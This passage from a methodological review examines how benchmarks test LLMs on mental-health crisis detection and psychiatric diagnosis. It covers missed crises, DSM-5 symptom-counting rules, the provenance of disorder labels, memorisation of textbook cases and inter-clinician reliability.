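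The teacher from the first section would be labeled passive and ongoing, since she has thought that she would be better off dead but has no plan. Active ideation involves intent, a method or preparation. Byun and colleagues match passive ideation to levels 1 to 3 of the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard clinical tool, and active ideation to levels 4 and 5, but on the scale itself, levels 2 and 3 count as active. Someone who has considered a method without intending to use it is at level 3, so the mapping makes them passive even though mentioning a method would make them active.

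Four mental health professionals labelled the posts. Two of them labelled the same 60 posts in each of three trial rounds, and after that each post had one annotator. In the third round, kappa was 1.00 for ongoing active ideation and 0.41 for ongoing domestic violence. It was around zero for past suicidal ideation and past self-harm, but those labels were so rare that kappa is not very informative for them. A psychologist later rechecked the 131 of 600 test posts whose labels differed from the answers of GPT and Claude models. This may favour those models, because mistakes they shared with the annotators were not rechecked.

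Claude Sonnet 4 gave exactly the right set of labels for 82.2% of the posts, and GPT-5 for 81.8%. Always answering "no crisis" would have given 31%. Macro recall, the unweighted average of recall over all 15 labels, was 0.88 for GPT-5 and 0.80 for Claude. Almost all of this gap comes from three labels that occur 24 times in total: ongoing rape, ongoing child abuse and past passive ideation. For ongoing active ideation, Claude missed 2 of 54 cases and GPT-5 missed 5.

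Those misses could be serious or minor. A model that labels a current suicide plan as passive ideation at least signals danger, unlike one that answers "no crisis", but both count as the same error.

### The cost of a missed case

The precision and recall that Byun and colleagues report for "no crisis" let us calculate how often each model missed a crisis entirely. Of the 600 posts, 414 contained a crisis and 186 did not.

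| Model | Exact match | Crisis posts called "no crisis" | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.2% | 10 | 28 |
| GPT-5 | 81.8% | 11 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.2% | 3 | 33 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.5% | 33 | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.8% | 4 | 59 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.5% | 92 | 32 |

Exact match doesn't reliably predict how many crises a model misses, shown in the third column. Llama 3.3 70B had a lower exact-match score than gpt-oss-120b but missed 4 crises, while gpt-oss-120b missed 33. Llama also did better than GPT-5 at detecting whether a post contained any crisis, if missing a crisis is more than about five times as bad as raising a false alarm. Gemini's row leaves out 14 posts that its content filter blocked, and in a real service the people who wrote them would have had no assessment.

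Further training can raise a model's exact-match score but lower its recall. Byun and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B further on posts that three other models had labelled by majority vote. Exact match rose from 72.8% to 77.8%, but macro recall fell from 74.0% to 70.6%. They suggest that the model had become less likely to assign labels and had seen too few examples of the rare crises.

False alarms are a problem too. Zirikly and colleagues expected that a simple at-risk flag would pick out far more people than clinicians could help, so they asked for four grades. The number of false alarms worth accepting to catch one crisis depends on what happens after someone is flagged. Showing someone a helpline number does little harm, but sending the police to their home can be harmful. A benchmark can't determine how many false alarms are acceptable, but its results can show misses and false alarms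 separately.

### Why neither skill is evidence of the other

A model could get every label in CRADLE Bench right without being able to diagnose anything, because the teacher's thoughts of death would be labeled passive and ongoing whatever her diagnosis. Tseriotou and colleagues say that the evidence that systems extract in their task cannot be used for diagnosis.

A good diagnosis score is equally weak evidence that a model detects risk. Sun and colleagues' MentalDx Bench labels each record only with a category and a disorder, so an answer of "recurrent depressive disorder" is scored correct whether or not the model detected that the patient was suicidal. The teacher has one more symptom than a depressive episode requires, so a model that missed her thoughts of death could still diagnose her correctly.

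## How symptoms are combined into a disorder

A model can miss a symptom and still diagnose depression correctly, because the manuals require a minimum number of symptoms rather than every one. A benchmark with disorder labels gives a single score that combines how well a model finds symptoms and how well it applies this threshold and the other criteria.

### The DSM-5 rule for major depression

DSM-5 lists nine symptoms: depressed mood, loss of interest or pleasure, changes in appetite or weight, sleeping too little or too much, psychomotor changes, fatigue, worthlessness or excessive guilt, poor concentration, and recurrent thoughts of death or suicide. ICD-11 adds hopelessness, which makes ten. Depressed mood and loss of interest are the core symptoms. The current wording, reprinted in UpToDate's *DSM-5-TR diagnostic criteria for a major depressive episode* (2024), amounts to an algorithm:

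1. Mark the symptoms that were present during the same two weeks and are a change from before. Most must occur nearly every day. Leave out any that clearly come from another medical condition.
2. Count them. Stop if there are fewer than five.
3. Stop if neither core symptom is among them.
4. Check that the symptoms cause significant distress or impair work, social life or another important area.
5. Rule out drugs, medication and physical illness as the cause. A patient who gets this far has had a major depressive episode.
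6. Rule out schizophrenia and related psychotic disorders as a better explanation.
7. Rule out any earlier manic or hypomanic episode. What remains is major depressive disorder.

The teacher has six of the nine symptoms and passes every step. When her record includes the two weeks of mania, she fails only step 7. Symptom labels provide the input for steps 2 and 3 but little of what the other steps need.

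### Why 227 combinations count as depression

Nine symptoms can be present or absent in 2⁹ = 512 ways. Exactly half of these, 256, contain five or more symptoms:

126 (five symptoms) + 84 (six) + 36 (seven) + 9 (eight) + 1 (all nine) = 256

Of the 256 combinations, 29 contain no core symptom (21 sets of five, 7 sets of six and 1 set of seven, all drawn from the other seven symptoms). The remaining 227 satisfy steps 2 and 3.

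*Heterogeneity in major depression and its melancholic and atypical specifiers* (Lorenzo-Luaces, Buss and Fried, 2021) cites a study of 1,566 psychiatric outpatients in which 170 of the 227 possible symptom combinations occurred. The paper also gives a count of 10,377 combinations when compound symptoms are split, so that insomnia and sleeping too much are different symptoms. Its remark that two people with the diagnosis may share no symptoms holds only for this finer count, because any two sets of five from the original nine symptoms overlap in at least one.

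A benchmark that labels a record only "major depressive disorder" counts that diagnosis as correct regardless of which of the 227 qualifying symptom combinations the model inferred.

### How errors in single symptoms add up

Suppose a detector has 90% sensitivity (recall) and 90% specificity on each symptom, so it finds nine in ten of the symptoms that are present and wrongly marks one in ten of those that are absent. Suppose also that its errors are independent. This example leaves out the core-symptom rule for now.

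For a patient with exactly five symptoms, the detector finds all five with a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59%. It can also reach the threshold by missing one symptom and wrongly marking another. This adds 12 percentage points, so the detector puts the patient at the threshold 71% of the time. About one in six of these correct answers includes a symptom the patient doesn't have. The detector wrongly puts a patient with four symptoms at the threshold 29% of the time, which is 100% minus 71% because the two error rates are equal.

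| Symptoms actually present | Chance that the detector counts five or more |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2% |
| 3 | 9% |
| 4 | 29% |
| 5 | 71% |
| 6 | 91% |
| 7 | 98% |

The core-symptom rule changes little. For a patient with five symptoms of which only one is core, it lowers the 71% to 69%.

The same detector can score well or poorly depending on who is in the dataset. Patients with seven or eight symptoms are nearly always classified correctly, while a screening sample with many people at four or five would produce many errors. The disorder score can also be much higher than the symptom score. The detector gets all nine symptoms right for only 39% of patients, but it reaches the required count for the teacher, who has six symptoms, 91% of the time.

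Real errors tend to cluster, for instance when a patient says little and leaves several symptoms unmentioned. In the extreme case, a detector finds all of a patient's symptoms nine times in ten and none of them the rest of the time. Patients with five and with seven symptoms would then both fall short 10% of the time, instead of 29% and 2% respectively. Ninety per cent is also higher than many of the systems described so far achieved, including that of Li and colleagues when it had to tell present symptoms from absent ones.

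### Symptom features in PsySym

In *Symptom Identification for Interpretable Detection of Multiple Mental Disorders*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of whether symptom labels help to detect disorders. They first drew up a graph linking seven disorders to 38 symptoms, mostly from the DSM-5 criteria, and then used it to build PsySym, a set of 8,554 Reddit sentences. Some symptoms, such as depressed mood and inattention, belong to as many as five disorders.

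Three volunteers, from a group of 31 that included professional psychiatrists, labelled each sentence. They decided whether the sentence was relevant to a symptom, and then whether the symptom was present or was denied or uncertain. Average kappa was 0.77 for relevance but only 0.25 for presence. In response, Zhang and colleagues trained their model on the share of annotators who were uncertain instead of forcing a yes or no.

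They then used the trained models to extract symptoms from the posts of 5,624 Reddit users who had reported a diagnosis and 20,981 who had not. A neural network predicted each user's disorder from either the text or the 38 symptom probabilities.

| Input | Average F1 over nine disorders |
|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.44 |
| Text, encoded by BERT | 0.51 |
| Symptom probabilities | 0.55 |
| Symptom probabilities, weighted by presence and by whether the post is about the writer | 0.57 |

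Symptoms improved detection even though they represent each post with 38 numbers, while BERT uses 768. The weighting added only a small further gain, but this suggests that distinguishing present symptoms from denied ones is useful even when annotators agree poorly on the distinction.

Zhang and colleagues tested each classifier on separating people with one disorder from control users who had never posted in a mental health forum. They left out people with other disorders, so the classifiers never had to tell disorders apart. The network learned its own way of combining symptoms and did not apply DSM-5's counts or exclusions. The gain from 0.51 to 0.57 therefore shows that symptoms carry information about disorders, but not that a system can apply the diagnostic rule.

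### Giving models the experts' decision rules

LLMs tend to name too many disorders when asked for a diagnosis directly. In *Integrating expert knowledge into large language models improves performance for psychiatric reasoning*, Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026) tested three GPT models on case vignettes from the *DSM-5-TR Clinical Cases* book, which includes the case writers' diagnoses. The best model, GPT-4o from 2024, named 76.7% of the correct diagnoses, but only 40.4% of the diagnoses it gave were correct (its positive predictive value, or precision).

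The alternative was to make the model follow an expert's reasoning. *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions* (Dolan, 2026) describes how the team turned decision trees from a DSM-5-TR handbook of differential diagnosis into yes-or-no questions. The model answered these questions about the vignette, such as whether a symptom had lasted long enough, and its answers determined which branch to follow. GPT-4o's PPV rose to 65.3%, while its sensitivity fell to 70.9%. That fall was not significant, but sensitivity dropped significantly in four of the six experiments.

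The gain came mainly from removing wrong diagnoses, as expected from a procedure that enforces exclusions. The answers to individual questions also revealed misreadings that would not have been visible in a final diagnosis. While refining the prompts on a separate set of vignettes, the researchers saw models confuse substance use with the side effects of medicines and misinterpret "ego-dystonic", which describes thoughts that feel alien to the person having them. They reworded the questions to fix these errors, so part of the improvement may come from careful prompt writing rather than from the trees.

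Sarma told Dolan that vignettes are much easier to diagnose than real patients and that performance would probably be much worse in practice. A vignette's author has already chosen the relevant facts and left out most of the rest.

### Simulated reasoning and a second look

Newer models generate intermediate text before answering, and this might replace hand-written rules. In *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models* (June 2026), Sarma, Hanss and colleagues compared two such reasoning models, o3-pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with two models that answered directly, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They tested all four models, which date from 2025, on 106 vignettes with 163 reference diagnoses.

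They also added a check that could only remove diagnoses. The model compared its own diagnoses two at a time to determine whether the patient needed both or whether one was better explained by the other.

| Model | Check | Diagnoses given | Correct | Wrong | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 257 | 124 | 133 | 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 200 | 121 | 79 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 233 | 125 | 108 | 38 |
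| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 192 | 120 | 72 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 213 | 127 | 86 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 188 | 121 | 67 | 42 |
| o3-pro | No | 183 | 135 | 48 | 28 |
| o3-pro | Yes | 166 | 126 | 40 | 37 |

Reasoning and the check each significantly raised positive predictive value without significantly changing sensitivity. Better models overdiagnosed less. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more wrong diagnoses than right ones, while o3-pro gave about one wrong diagnosis for every three right ones.

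The counts cast doubt on Sarma and colleagues' conclusion that o3-pro with the check is the best combination. The check removed 54 wrong diagnoses and 3 correct ones for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 8 wrong and 9 correct for o3-pro. F1 calculated from the totals is 0.78 for o3-pro without the check and 0.77 with it, so a rule that helps a weak model may not help a stronger one.

Every model gave at least one diagnosis for the one vignette that had none, but the prompt stated that the patient had "one or more" diagnoses, so this is not clear evidence of overdiagnosis. The matching was also lenient, since it ignored specifiers such as severity and merged some related conditions. The researchers found no sign that the models had memorised the book, but could not rule it out.

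### A test of clinical scoresheets

Clinics also use rating scales, in which a clinician or patient scores a list of items and a cut-off on the total suggests a diagnosis. *Aiding Large Language Models Using Clinical Scoresheets for Neurobehavioral Diagnostic Classification* (Lin, Rasool and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such scales help chatbots classify depression, autism and aphasia, a language disorder that usually follows brain damage. The depression test used 189 interviews conducted by a simulated agent, 56 of them with patients. Chatbots either gave a diagnosis directly or rated the items of Burns's depression checklist, to which the researchers then applied the cut-off.

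Without the checklist, GPT-4 recognised 94% of the patients but cleared only 8% of the others, so it called about 122 of 133 people without the condition depressed. With the checklist, sensitivity fell to 52% and specificity rose to 56%, which is close to tossing a coin. GPT-4o with the checklist had an accuracy of 70.9%, barely above the 70.4% for always answering "not depressed". Its F1 of 0.08 implies that it flagged only about two of the 56 patients. (The paper also lists a sensitivity of 0.43 for it, which cannot be squared with those two figures.)

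These results are weak evidence against scoresheets, because the chatbots often filled them in with ratings unrelated to the patient, and applying a cut-off to such ratings cannot produce a reliable diagnosis. Lin and colleagues uploaded all the interviews in a single file, and the ratings sometimes formed a repeating sequence such as 3, 2, 1, 0. All five of GPT-4o's rounds with the depression checklist showed such patterns. Lin and colleagues also note that many transcripts lacked the information needed to rate every item, and they suggest giving the models one interview at a time.

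### Tracing a wrong disorder to its cause

If a benchmark labels both symptoms and disorders in the same records, an evaluator can find out why a model's diagnosis was wrong. One way is to run the written rule as code on the symptoms the model marked. If this gives the correct disorder, the model found the symptoms it needed but combined them incorrectly. Another way is to give the model the reference symptoms instead of its own. If its diagnosis becomes correct, the model had missed or invented a symptom.

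Four invented answers for the teacher illustrate the difference:

| Symptoms marked | Answer | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Four; loss of interest and appetite missing | No depressive episode | Detection. The rule gives this answer for four symptoms. |
| All six | No depressive episode, because she still teaches | The rule. Falling behind at work and avoiding friends is enough impairment. |
| All six | Single episode | The history. The model ignored the spell six years ago. |
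| Five; thoughts of death missing | Recurrent depressive disorder | Detection, although the diagnosis is correct. |

Scoring by disorder label alone would mark the first three answers wrong without distinguishing them, and would mark the fourth correct. Symptom labels separate the first from the second, but distinguishing the third requires a label for earlier episodes, which symptom datasets rarely have. Duration can cause a similar problem. In *MentalBench* (2026), models confuse persistent depressive disorder with major depression, probably because of the rule that the persistent form must last two years.

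Chen (2026), in *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought*, ran the first kind of check on severity labels for Reddit posts. Three models, Qwen3.5-9B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, marked each of the nine depression symptoms as present, absent or unclear in each post, then chose a severity grade. Chen also computed a grade from the same marks with a fixed rule that counted symptoms and graded a post as severe if it had five or more, the DSM-5 threshold. Since both grades used the same marks, any difference between them had to come from how the marks were combined.

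The count missed more severe posts than the models' own grades did on two datasets. On DepSign, which is drawn from mental health forums, the grades missed 13 to 19 of the 50 severe posts, depending on the model, and the count missed 37 to 44. On DepSeverity, the grades missed 40 to 44 of 56 severe posts and the count missed 55 or 56.

The reason is probably that people don't mention all their symptoms in a post. The models marked about two symptoms per post as present on DepSign and fewer than one on DepSeverity. They marked nearly all the others as unclear, which the count treats as absent. Someone with six symptoms who writes about three of them gets a score of three. A clinician would ask about the other three before applying the threshold.

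Lowering the threshold to suit the posts can improve agreement, but then the rule is no longer DSM-5's. When Chen fitted the cut-offs to 600 labelled DepSeverity posts, the best setting for the smallest model classed any post with two or more symptoms as severe. Even so, that system missed 43 of the 56 severe posts.

Counting symptoms makes grades more consistent across repeated runs. When Chen repeated identical runs of the two larger models on DepSeverity, 105 and 132 of 706 grades changed if the model reasoned freely and chose the grade itself, compared with 21 and 29 if the model extracted symptoms and a count set the grade. Counting can also reduce overestimates of severity. Qwen, reasoning freely, called 526 of the 706 DepSign posts severe, and the count reduced this to 38. As with Sarma and colleagues' decision trees, the fixed rule produced fewer false positives and more misses, but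 here there were far more misses.

An overall score can improve even as a model misses more severe cases. When Chen replaced DeepSeek's direct answers on DepSign with extracted symptoms and fitted cut-offs, weighted kappa rose from 0.11 to 0.20, but the number of severe posts missed rose from 9 to 49 out of 50.

Errors in weighing evidence are harder to identify than errors in counting. *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026) reports that when GPT-4.1 Mini failed to recognise anxiety disorders and PTSD in interviews, its explanations often mentioned the symptoms but also coping or social support. This suggests that the model found the symptoms but discounted them, though a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

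Tracing also depends on correct reference labels, and symptom evidence can cast doubt on them. Zhang and colleagues describe a Reddit user whose posts showed only symptoms of autism, though their automatic search had labelled the user with autism, an eating disorder and PTSD. They attributed the other two labels to search errors. That is plausible, but the user may have had those disorders without writing about the symptoms.

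The doubt is larger for DepSeverity. Chen, who is not a clinician but has worked with clinicians for years, graded 100 of its posts using the DSM-5 symptoms and a standard questionnaire's severity bands. Thirteen of the 25 posts labelled severe seemed to have no depressive content. None of the posts came from a forum about depression. A simple classifier that used only details such as the forum, the votes and an older stress label reached a weighted kappa of 0.33, against 0.22 to 0.30 for LLMs that answered directly. Some of the severe posts counted as missed in this dataset may therefore be mislabelled, so DepSign is better evidence that counting misses severe cases.

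## Where disorder labels come from and how reliable they are

Disorder labels raise the same doubts as DepSeverity's labels, because someone has to decide which disorder each person has. The teacher could get the label "depression" by writing on Reddit that a doctor had diagnosed her, by answering a researcher's standard questions, or by leaving hospital with that diagnosis in her chart. If she were invented for a textbook, the author would have chosen the label and written her to illustrate depression. Each route leaves its own clues in the text, which a model can use to find the label without weighing the symptoms.

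### A user's own statement

Large social media datasets usually label users by their own unverified reports of a diagnosis. Cohan, Soldaini and colleagues (2018) built *SMHD* by searching Reddit posts from 2006 to 2017 for phrases such as "I was diagnosed with" within 40 characters of the name of one of nine conditions. They dropped users who denied having a diagnosis and users with fewer than 50 posts on other subjects. Their main dataset has 20,406 users who reported a diagnosis and 335,952 controls.

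SMHD's labels mix single disorders with groups of disorders, although the MentalDx Bench comparison lists the dataset at the disorder level. PTSD, autism and ADHD are single disorders. The other six labels, including depression and schizophrenia, each cover a whole DSM-5 group. The teacher would be in the "depression" group whether she had one episode, several, or dysthymic disorder.

To check their search patterns, Cohan and colleagues read 900 matching posts, 100 for each condition. On average, 95.8% reported the diagnosis the pattern was meant to find. Most errors came from posts that reported one diagnosis and mentioned another problem nearby, such as a diagnosis of depression and "an anxiety problem". They checked only what the posts said, not whether a doctor had made the diagnosis, which criteria the doctor had used, or whether the diagnosis was right.

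A model could most easily identify diagnosed users by the subject of their posts, since people with OCD often write about OCD. Cohan and colleagues therefore removed every post that appeared in a mental health forum or contained a mental health term. They also chose controls who had posted in the same forums as the diagnosed users. Controls still had about twice as many posts (310 on average, against roughly 160), and their posts were much shorter. Cohan and colleagues also accepted as controls only people who had never used a mental health term in any post. This made the controls an unusual group, because many people without a disorder have written "depressed" at some point, sometimes in a non-clinical sense.

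The best classifiers of 2018 reached an F1 between 0.45 and 0.58 at separating users with one condition from controls, and the best F1 for naming the conditions a user had reported was 0.28. More than a quarter of the diagnosed users had reported at least two conditions.

### Self-report models tested on patients

Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, tested whether models trained on such labels recognise patients. They used schizophrenia and trained one model on each of four kinds of label:

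- **Following:** 861 Twitter users who followed a schizophrenia support organisation.
- **Self-report:** 412 users who had tweeted that they had a diagnosis.
- **Appraised self-report:** 153 users whose statements two psychiatrists judged genuine after reading the tweet and the 20 around it.
- **Structured interview:** 68 patients whose diagnosis clinicians had established with the help of the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM-5 (SCID), a fixed sequence of questions that follows the manual's criteria.

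Ernala and colleagues also trained each model on a matching control group, then tested all four on 20 other patients with interview-based diagnoses and 9 healthy people. The table gives each model's area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model ranks a random patient above a random control, where 0.5 is chance.

| Training labels | AUC on the same kind of data | AUC on the 29 test cases | Patients flagged (of 20) | Healthy people flagged (of 9) |
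|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
| Self-report | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 | 7 |
| Appraised self-report | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 | 8 |
| Structured interview | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 | 1 |

The model with the best score on its own data did worst on patients. It had learned the vocabulary of people interested in mental health, so it flagged a healthy participant who had joked about being mentally ill. It also treated swearing as a sign of health, although one patient swore a lot. The model built with the psychiatrists' appraisal did better but still flagged nearly everyone.

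These results have two weaknesses. First, with only 29 test cases, the AUC of 0.38 has a rough 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 0.6. The self-report model clearly performed worse than it did on its own data, but its true performance may be at chance rather than below it. Second, the platform changed along with the labels. The first three models were trained on Twitter data, while 99% of the posts by patients and healthy participants came from Facebook. The interview-based model was trained on Facebook posts, which gave it an advantage unrelated to the quality of its labels.

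A change of platform alone can substantially reduce a model's performance, as Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020) found in *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?* when they moved depression models from one platform to another. They also identified confounding factors that can lead researchers to overestimate how well a classifier works. Their study and Ernala and colleagues' show that a self-report score does not carry over to other people and other sites, but they do not establish how much of the loss comes from wrong labels.

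*SMHD* attaches a diagnosis to everything a user wrote over as many as twelve years, although depression comes and goes. If the teacher had posted throughout, her cheerful posts between the two episodes would count as examples of depressed language. *Then and Now* (2022) points out that earlier research had not examined how this affects the models. *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* (2025) lists the clinical validity of such models, and how to guarantee it, among the questions this research has raised.

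### MATCHA and the community as a label

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) are more careful about what their labels mean in *MATCHA*. They collected 1.8 million posts from the Chinese platform Weibo, covering seven disorders and a control group. Each disorder group consists of people who posted in a forum about that disorder. Within each group, they separately marked the users who had disclosed a diagnosis, medication or treatment. These made up only 9% to 29% of the forum's users, depending on the disorder.

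The LLM Qwen3 decided which posts contained a disclosure. Three researchers judged 200 of the posts without seeing its decisions, and they agreed with it on 88 of the 100 it had marked as disclosures. It also missed 18 disclosures. As with *SMHD*, the check tested whether posts contained disclosures, not whether the writers had the disorders.

For ADHD and autism, Jin and colleagues also accepted statements by relatives. A mother who writes about her son's autism diagnosis therefore counts as a positive case for autism. Writers in these two groups used "she" and "he" more than the controls did, which is consistent with some of them writing about relatives. A classifier trained on the autism group may partly learn to recognise parents.

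Jin and colleagues found their controls by searching for everyday words such as "breakfast". They then trained simple classifiers on word frequencies to tell each disorder group from the controls. The table shows macro F1 averaged over the seven disorders.

| Text | Original | Disorder names and clinical terms masked |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the disorder's forum | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Posts on users' own pages | 0.84 | 0.83 |

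Masking the obvious words barely lowered the scores, so the classifiers must have relied on something else. This could have been symptoms, age, interests or anything else that distinguishes members of a support forum from people who write about everyday topics. Jin and colleagues state that the test predicts group membership, not a diagnosis. That caution is justified, since following a support organisation was the label that failed worst in Ernala and colleagues' test.

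A comparison of four disorders on Weibo and Twitter found that the word use of people in the Weibo depression group was closer to that of other Weibo groups than to that of the Twitter depression group. The platforms differ in language, culture and how the researchers found users, so the comparison cannot show which of these differences matters. But it suggests why a model trained on one platform may fail on another.

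### A structured interview

An interview like the SCID removes much of this uncertainty. A trained person asks about every criterion, including duration and exclusions, so the label at least reflects the manual's rules. It can still differ from the diagnosis the person would get in ordinary care. *Navigating young minds* compares clinicians' diagnoses with those from the Greek version of K-SADS-PL, a structured interview for children and adolescents. Agreement was good for most disorders (kappa 0.65 to 0.83) but lower for panic disorder (0.49), and the interview found every disorder more often than the clinicians had. Two benchmarks drawn from the same clinic could therefore have different base rates just because one took its labels from interviews and the other from charts.

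If the benchmark text is the interview itself, the interviewer's questions may reveal the label. Structured interviews usually move on to the next disorder when a person denies the core symptoms, so further questions about appetite, guilt and concentration suggest that the person confirmed low mood or loss of interest. A model could use this pattern without using the replies. Ernala and colleagues avoided the problem because their models used social media posts rather than the interviews.

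An "interview dataset" does not always have interview-based labels. Puspo and colleagues found that interviews supply the text for 48% of clinical datasets in their review. But in one set of interviews conducted by a virtual agent, the labels come from the PHQ-8, a short self-report questionnaire. A correct answer on that dataset shows that the model can predict a questionnaire result from a conversation.

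### A hospital chart

Charts are the only one of these sources that records the diagnosis doctors acted on. The largest test of this kind, *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), used 9,923 inpatient records from six psychiatric centres in China. This is a different team from the one behind MentalDx Bench. The models read the main complaint, history and psychiatric examination in the admission notes and gave the most likely diagnosis. The reference label was the ICD-10 discharge diagnosis, confirmed by a senior physician.

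Pairs of psychiatrists graded each answer without knowing which model had given it. "Partly right" covers answers that were close but not exact, such as "anxiety disorder" for generalised anxiety disorder. The models ran in January 2025.

| Model | Exactly right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.0 | 71.7% | 16.3% | 12.0% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 69.3% | 17.8% | 12.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.8% | 16.1% | 15.2% |

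GPT-4.0 was exactly right for 77% of patients with schizophrenia and related disorders, 75% of those with mood disorders, and 45% of those with behavioural and emotional disorders that begin in childhood. It also did better with patients aged 60 or over (79%) than with adolescents (61%).

The F1 values the paper lists for the ten groups average 0.78 for the Chinese model GLM-4-Plus and 0.79 for GPT-4.0. However, the paper reports macro F1 over all groups as 0.71 and 0.66, which misleadingly suggests that GLM-4-Plus handles rare groups better. The reported scores match the sums of the ten values divided by 11 and 12, probably because the software counted answers outside the ten groups as extra groups with a score of zero.

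Whether 72% reflects diagnostic skill depends on how much of the doctor's conclusion is already in the notes. Sun, Yu and colleagues deleted the names of admission diagnoses but nothing else. They used only admission notes, so the models did not see how patients responded to treatment on the ward, but the notes could still mention earlier medication. Psychiatrists prescribe lithium mainly for bipolar disorder, and clozapine mainly for schizophrenia that has not responded to other drugs. A model that reads "previously took lithium" can answer "bipolar disorder" without considering the symptoms.

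Sun, Yu and colleagues checked some of the records for phrases that revealed the diagnosis and found no consistent pattern. They conclude that such phrases probably had a limited effect, but acknowledge that mentions of lithium and clozapine may have inflated accuracy for some disorders. They did not rerun the models with drug names masked, which would have measured that inflation directly.

Masking drug names would still leave clues in the doctor's wording. A psychiatrist who suspects mania asks more questions about it and writes "flight of ideas" where a relative would say "she jumps from one thing to another". An expert has already selected the relevant facts and interpreted them in the terms of the diagnostic manual before the model reads the note. This makes the task closer to guessing what the doctor thought than to diagnosing the patient.

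The higher accuracy for older patients might have a similar cause. Sun, Yu and colleagues attribute it to more stable symptoms and more complete records, but older patients also tend to have longer psychiatric histories, so their notes are more likely to mention earlier treatment. Similar accuracy at all six centres doesn't rule out such clues. Sun, Yu and colleagues take it as a sign that the models relied on core symptoms and not on local writing habits, but the centres all documented the examination in the same standard format, and a mention of lithium suggests the same diagnosis at any centre.

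The discharge label can also lower the models' scores. Doctors may revise a diagnosis after weeks of observation, so some labels may depend on facts that the admission note does not contain. The study has no human comparison, such as psychiatrists reading the same notes, so it is hard to say whether 72% is good.

### A textbook case

*PsychiatryBench* (Fouda, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) takes its material from psychiatric textbooks and casebooks. Most of its 5,188 items do not ask for a diagnosis; 467 ask for one in free text, and another 418 ask the model to assign categories and disorders from DSM-5-TR. The total counts some questions twice, because it includes both the 277 sets of matching questions and the 1,037 single questions split from them.

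The label on a textbook case is nearly certain to fit the text, because the case exists to illustrate the diagnosis. Fouda and colleagues also removed items that were ambiguous, too simple or redundant. They acknowledge that scores on such material may overestimate a model's reliability in everyday practice.

The two kinds of diagnostic item produced very different scores:

| Model | Free-text diagnosis, similarity to the book's answer | All categories exactly right | All disorders exactly right |
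|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 89.9 | 55% | 33% |
| GPT-5 Medium, thinking | 88.2 | 59% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 85.0 | 26% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.2 | 54% | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.6 | 46% | 34% |

The first column shows how similar each answer was to the book's, as rated by Llama 3.3 70B, which also rated its own answers. These scores are not percentages of correct diagnoses. For the other two columns, a model had to give the exact set of labels for each case, with no credit for getting one of two disorders right. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 85 on the first measure but had the right set of disorders for only 14% of the cases.

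All these scores may also be too high. Fouda and colleagues say the books are publicly accessible and probably in the models' training data, so some correct answers may come from memory. They did not test for this. The same doubt applies to Sarma and colleagues' vignettes, which come from one of these books.

It is a problem if a model remembers the answer to a particular case, but not if it has read a textbook, since psychiatrists learn from the same books. An evaluator could detect this kind of memory by changing a detail that changes the diagnosis. If the teacher were a published case, for example, the evaluator could add the fortnight of mania to her record. A model that still answered "recurrent depressive disorder" might be repeating the book. Fouda and colleagues decided against paraphrasing the cases because they thought it would make them less authentic, and they suggest using unpublished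 clinical material in future.

Newer models scored higher on PsychiatryBench, and Fouda and colleagues credit better architecture and training. That is plausible, but their data cannot separate those effects from possible memorisation through greater exposure to the books.

### How far clinicians agree

Interview and chart labels both rest on a clinician's judgement, and another clinician might judge differently. About fifty years ago, the US–UK diagnostic project found that American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than British ones, who were more likely to diagnose mood disorders. *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* describes how such findings led to explicit criteria in DSM-III and ICD-10. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial, calls reliability "the first test of validity for diagnosis".

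Explicit criteria did not end disagreement between clinicians. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) describes trials in which two clinicians interviewed the same patient on separate occasions, using their usual methods. The kappa for major depressive disorder was 0.28, which *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* reports as "questionable" and as a focus of criticism. David Kupfer, who led the revision, stressed the overall result, telling Psychiatric News (2012) that most diagnoses had "good to very good reliability". Reliability can be good for most diagnoses and still questionable for depression, which is the disorder that benchmarks test most.

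The ICD-11 field studies reported higher reliability than the DSM-5 trials, but their test was easier. According to *A critique of International Classification of Diseases 11th Revision criteria*, both clinicians attended the same interview, so they could disagree only about what the patient's answers meant. In the DSM-5 trials, the two clinicians interviewed the patient on different days, so they could also disagree because the patient felt better on the second day or because the second clinician asked about something the first had skipped. The higher figures are therefore not evidence that the ICD-11 criteria are more reliable.

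| Study | How the clinicians or raters worked | Disorder | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSM-5 field trials | Separate interviews, usual methods | Major depressive disorder | 0.28 |
| ICD-11 field studies | Same interview | Dysthymic disorder | 0.45 |
| ICD-11 field studies | Same interview | Social anxiety disorder | 0.88 |
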